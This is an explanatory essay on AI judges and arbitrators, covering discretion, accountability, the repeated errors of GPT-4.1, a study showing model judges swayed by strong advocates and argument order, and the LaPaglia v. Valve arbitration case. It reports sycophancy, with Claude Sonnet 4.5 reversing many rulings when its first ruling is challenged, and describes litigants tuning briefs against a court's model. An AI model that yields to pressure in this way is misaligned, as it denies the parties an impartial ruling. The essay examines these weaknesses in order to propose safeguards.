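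The argument for discretion is that lawmakers can't foresee every case, so a rule will sometimes produce a result that almost nobody would defend. The limit on damages is a good example. The judges took the test in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real limit as unconstitutional. According to figures that Posner and Saran cite, fourteen state supreme courts have done the same to similar limits, so the judges who resisted the limit in the test were not alone.

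Even so, a trial judge who avoids a bad rule by quietly choosing another state's law helps only one plaintiff. A ruling that the limit is unconstitutional helps later plaintiffs too, and gives reasons that people can criticise. In the war crimes experiment, no judge mentioned sympathy as a reason, and a losing party can hardly appeal against an influence that the judgment doesn't mention.

The case for a human judge is much stronger where the law requires a choice, as it does in much criminal sentencing. Following the law then means exercising discretion, and even if a model applies rules perfectly, someone must still decide who should exercise that discretion. It includes mercy, since a judge who gives a remorseful thief a shorter sentence, and explains why, is using a power that the legislature granted.

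### What else a human judge provides

**Accountability.** A judge's signature gives the losing party someone to complain about, but a more serious worry is how much power the model's maker would have. If one model decided most small claims, a company could change thousands of rulings by releasing an update, without a vote or public debate. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept judging by a machine that they can't influence through appointments. A judge who approves every draft would not protect against such changes. A court could reduce the danger by freezing the version it uses and testing any replacement in public, but it would still need officials who understand the tests and can refuse the update.

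*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gives two traditional reasons for hearing both sides: it is fair to the parties, and it makes the right answer more likely. A model can satisfy the second reason, since it can process every page the parties submit. Fairness is harder for a model to provide, because a mother who may lose custody of her child has good reason to want a decision from someone who knows what such a loss means. Weizenbaum objected to computer judges on similar grounds, and a more accurate model wouldn't answer his objection. But the public seems easy to satisfy, since people in experiments rated even minimal human review as fair. The argument for a human judge is also weaker in a dispute over an unpaid invoice that a judge would have decided on paper without meeting anyone.

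A model can make the same mistake in every case, which is harder to notice than the varied mistakes of different judges. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. If Wyoming had 200 such cases a year, judges who erred as often as those in the experiment would get about 46 wrong, and lawyers would notice the problem because the rulings conflicted. GPT-4.1 would get all 200 wrong, with no conflicting rulings to alert lawyers.

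A repeated error is easier to fix, but somebody has to find it first. Once they do, a court can correct the instructions and reopen all 200 cases, whereas it has no similar way to correct the 14 judges who got the South Dakota residence test wrong. A judge who decides a few cases from scratch, without seeing the model's answer, would find GPT-4.1's mistake almost at once. A judge who skims 200 well-written drafts might miss it, and a second copy of the same model probably would too.

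### Judges that a better advocate can sway

Manipulation may be the most practical objection. Suttle and Lillis took 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 versions of various models acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if only the merits mattered.

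The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to more than 90% of the time. In a second test with these two advocates, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

The lower figure may be due to chance, not the order of the arguments. It came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave its usual answer about 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. At that rate, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree roughly 8% to 15% of the time. The order clearly affected other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, but reversing the order changed 18% of its rulings. A litigant has reason to object whether the result depends on chance or on who argues first.

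Suttle explains in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, an essay on the research, that a good judge listens to argument but doesn't give in too easily. Some of what persuaded the AI judges was legal substance. When the same model argued both sides, the version that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Suttle nevertheless told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that courts can't treat models as "objective analysts of law or facts".

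The experiment used only models as judges, so it can't show that human judges would be better at resisting a good advocate. Clients pay a lot for good barristers, presumably because they think good advocacy sways judges. The models are also about a year old, and the 15 cases were deliberately hard. An advocate should have much less influence on the outcome of a clear claim for an unpaid bill.

A wealthy litigant could test hundreds of versions of a brief on the court's own model and file the one that wins most often, which isn't possible with a human judge. A court could make this harder by keeping its model private or giving both sides the same access to it. It would also help if a human judge formed a view before reading the model's draft, because the litigant chose the brief for its effect on the model.

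The study's results are a warning for any court that wants to let the losing side object to a draft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its position in 11% to 18% of trials after reading an argument for the opposite side. When the prompt also contained its first ruling and the argument came as a reply, it changed its position in 55% to 66% of trials. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A person should therefore decide whether such an objection has merit.

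### Arbitration as a practical test

Arbitrators can try AI decisions on people who have agreed to them. The American Arbitration Association already does this for construction disputes. A model drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it.

This is a sensible place to start because the disputes involve only documents, so nobody has to judge a witness's manner. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that a competitor, JAMS, has been more cautious. JAMS offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines only for cases that involve AI systems.

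The association could use the service to measure what its human arbitrators contribute. It could keep each draft with the final award and ask independent arbitrators to choose the better one without telling them which is which. If they usually preferred the final award, the human's work would be worth the fee. If they preferred the drafts, the case for mandatory review would be much weaker, at least for construction disputes decided on documents alone.

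Consent is much less convincing when an arbitration clause comes with a product. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, a platform owned by Valve. Under Steam's subscriber agreement, disputes had to go to arbitration. He claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had cost him about $3,267 in higher prices. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025.

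LaPaglia asked a federal court to cancel the award on three grounds, one of which was that Saydah had handed his role to AI (Morrow, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). The agreement promised "a neutral arbitrator" and a statement of reasons, and LaPaglia argued that this meant a human's reasoning. Courts had cancelled awards when an arbitrator let another person decide, and he wanted the same rule to apply when an arbitrator let a program decide.

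That argument deserves an answer, but the evidence for it was thin. The award contained statements about the games industry that, according to LaPaglia, appeared nowhere in the record, such as one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. Reynolds points out in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that Saydah issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. Either could have an innocent explanation, because arbitrators sometimes write quickly or rely on things they think they know.

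The remaining evidence was almost worthless. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that an AI probably did. Valve replied that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that doesn't contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traced the quotation to a note printed with the case, which a legal AI company had reproduced on its website.

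In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California never reached these issues. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition on 9 December because the court had no jurisdiction. The petition raised no question of federal law, and because the award was for $0, it didn't meet the alternative requirement of a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

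Most consumers who suspect that an AI decided their arbitration will have trouble challenging the award in federal court. CPR's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Arbitration Act Litigation Stays Provide Jurisdiction* explains that a free-standing petition to cancel an award needs its own basis for federal jurisdiction. Small claims rarely have one, so state courts are likely to hear many of these challenges. In California, SB 574's ban on arbitrators delegating decisions to AI may help the losing party from January 2027.

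Even a court with jurisdiction would give LaPaglia limited help, because judges review arbitration awards with great deference and let most legal mistakes stand. The human arbitrator's review therefore matters more than that of a judge who approves a draft in court, whose mistakes can be appealed. If the arbitrator misses an error in the model's award, the parties will usually have to accept it.
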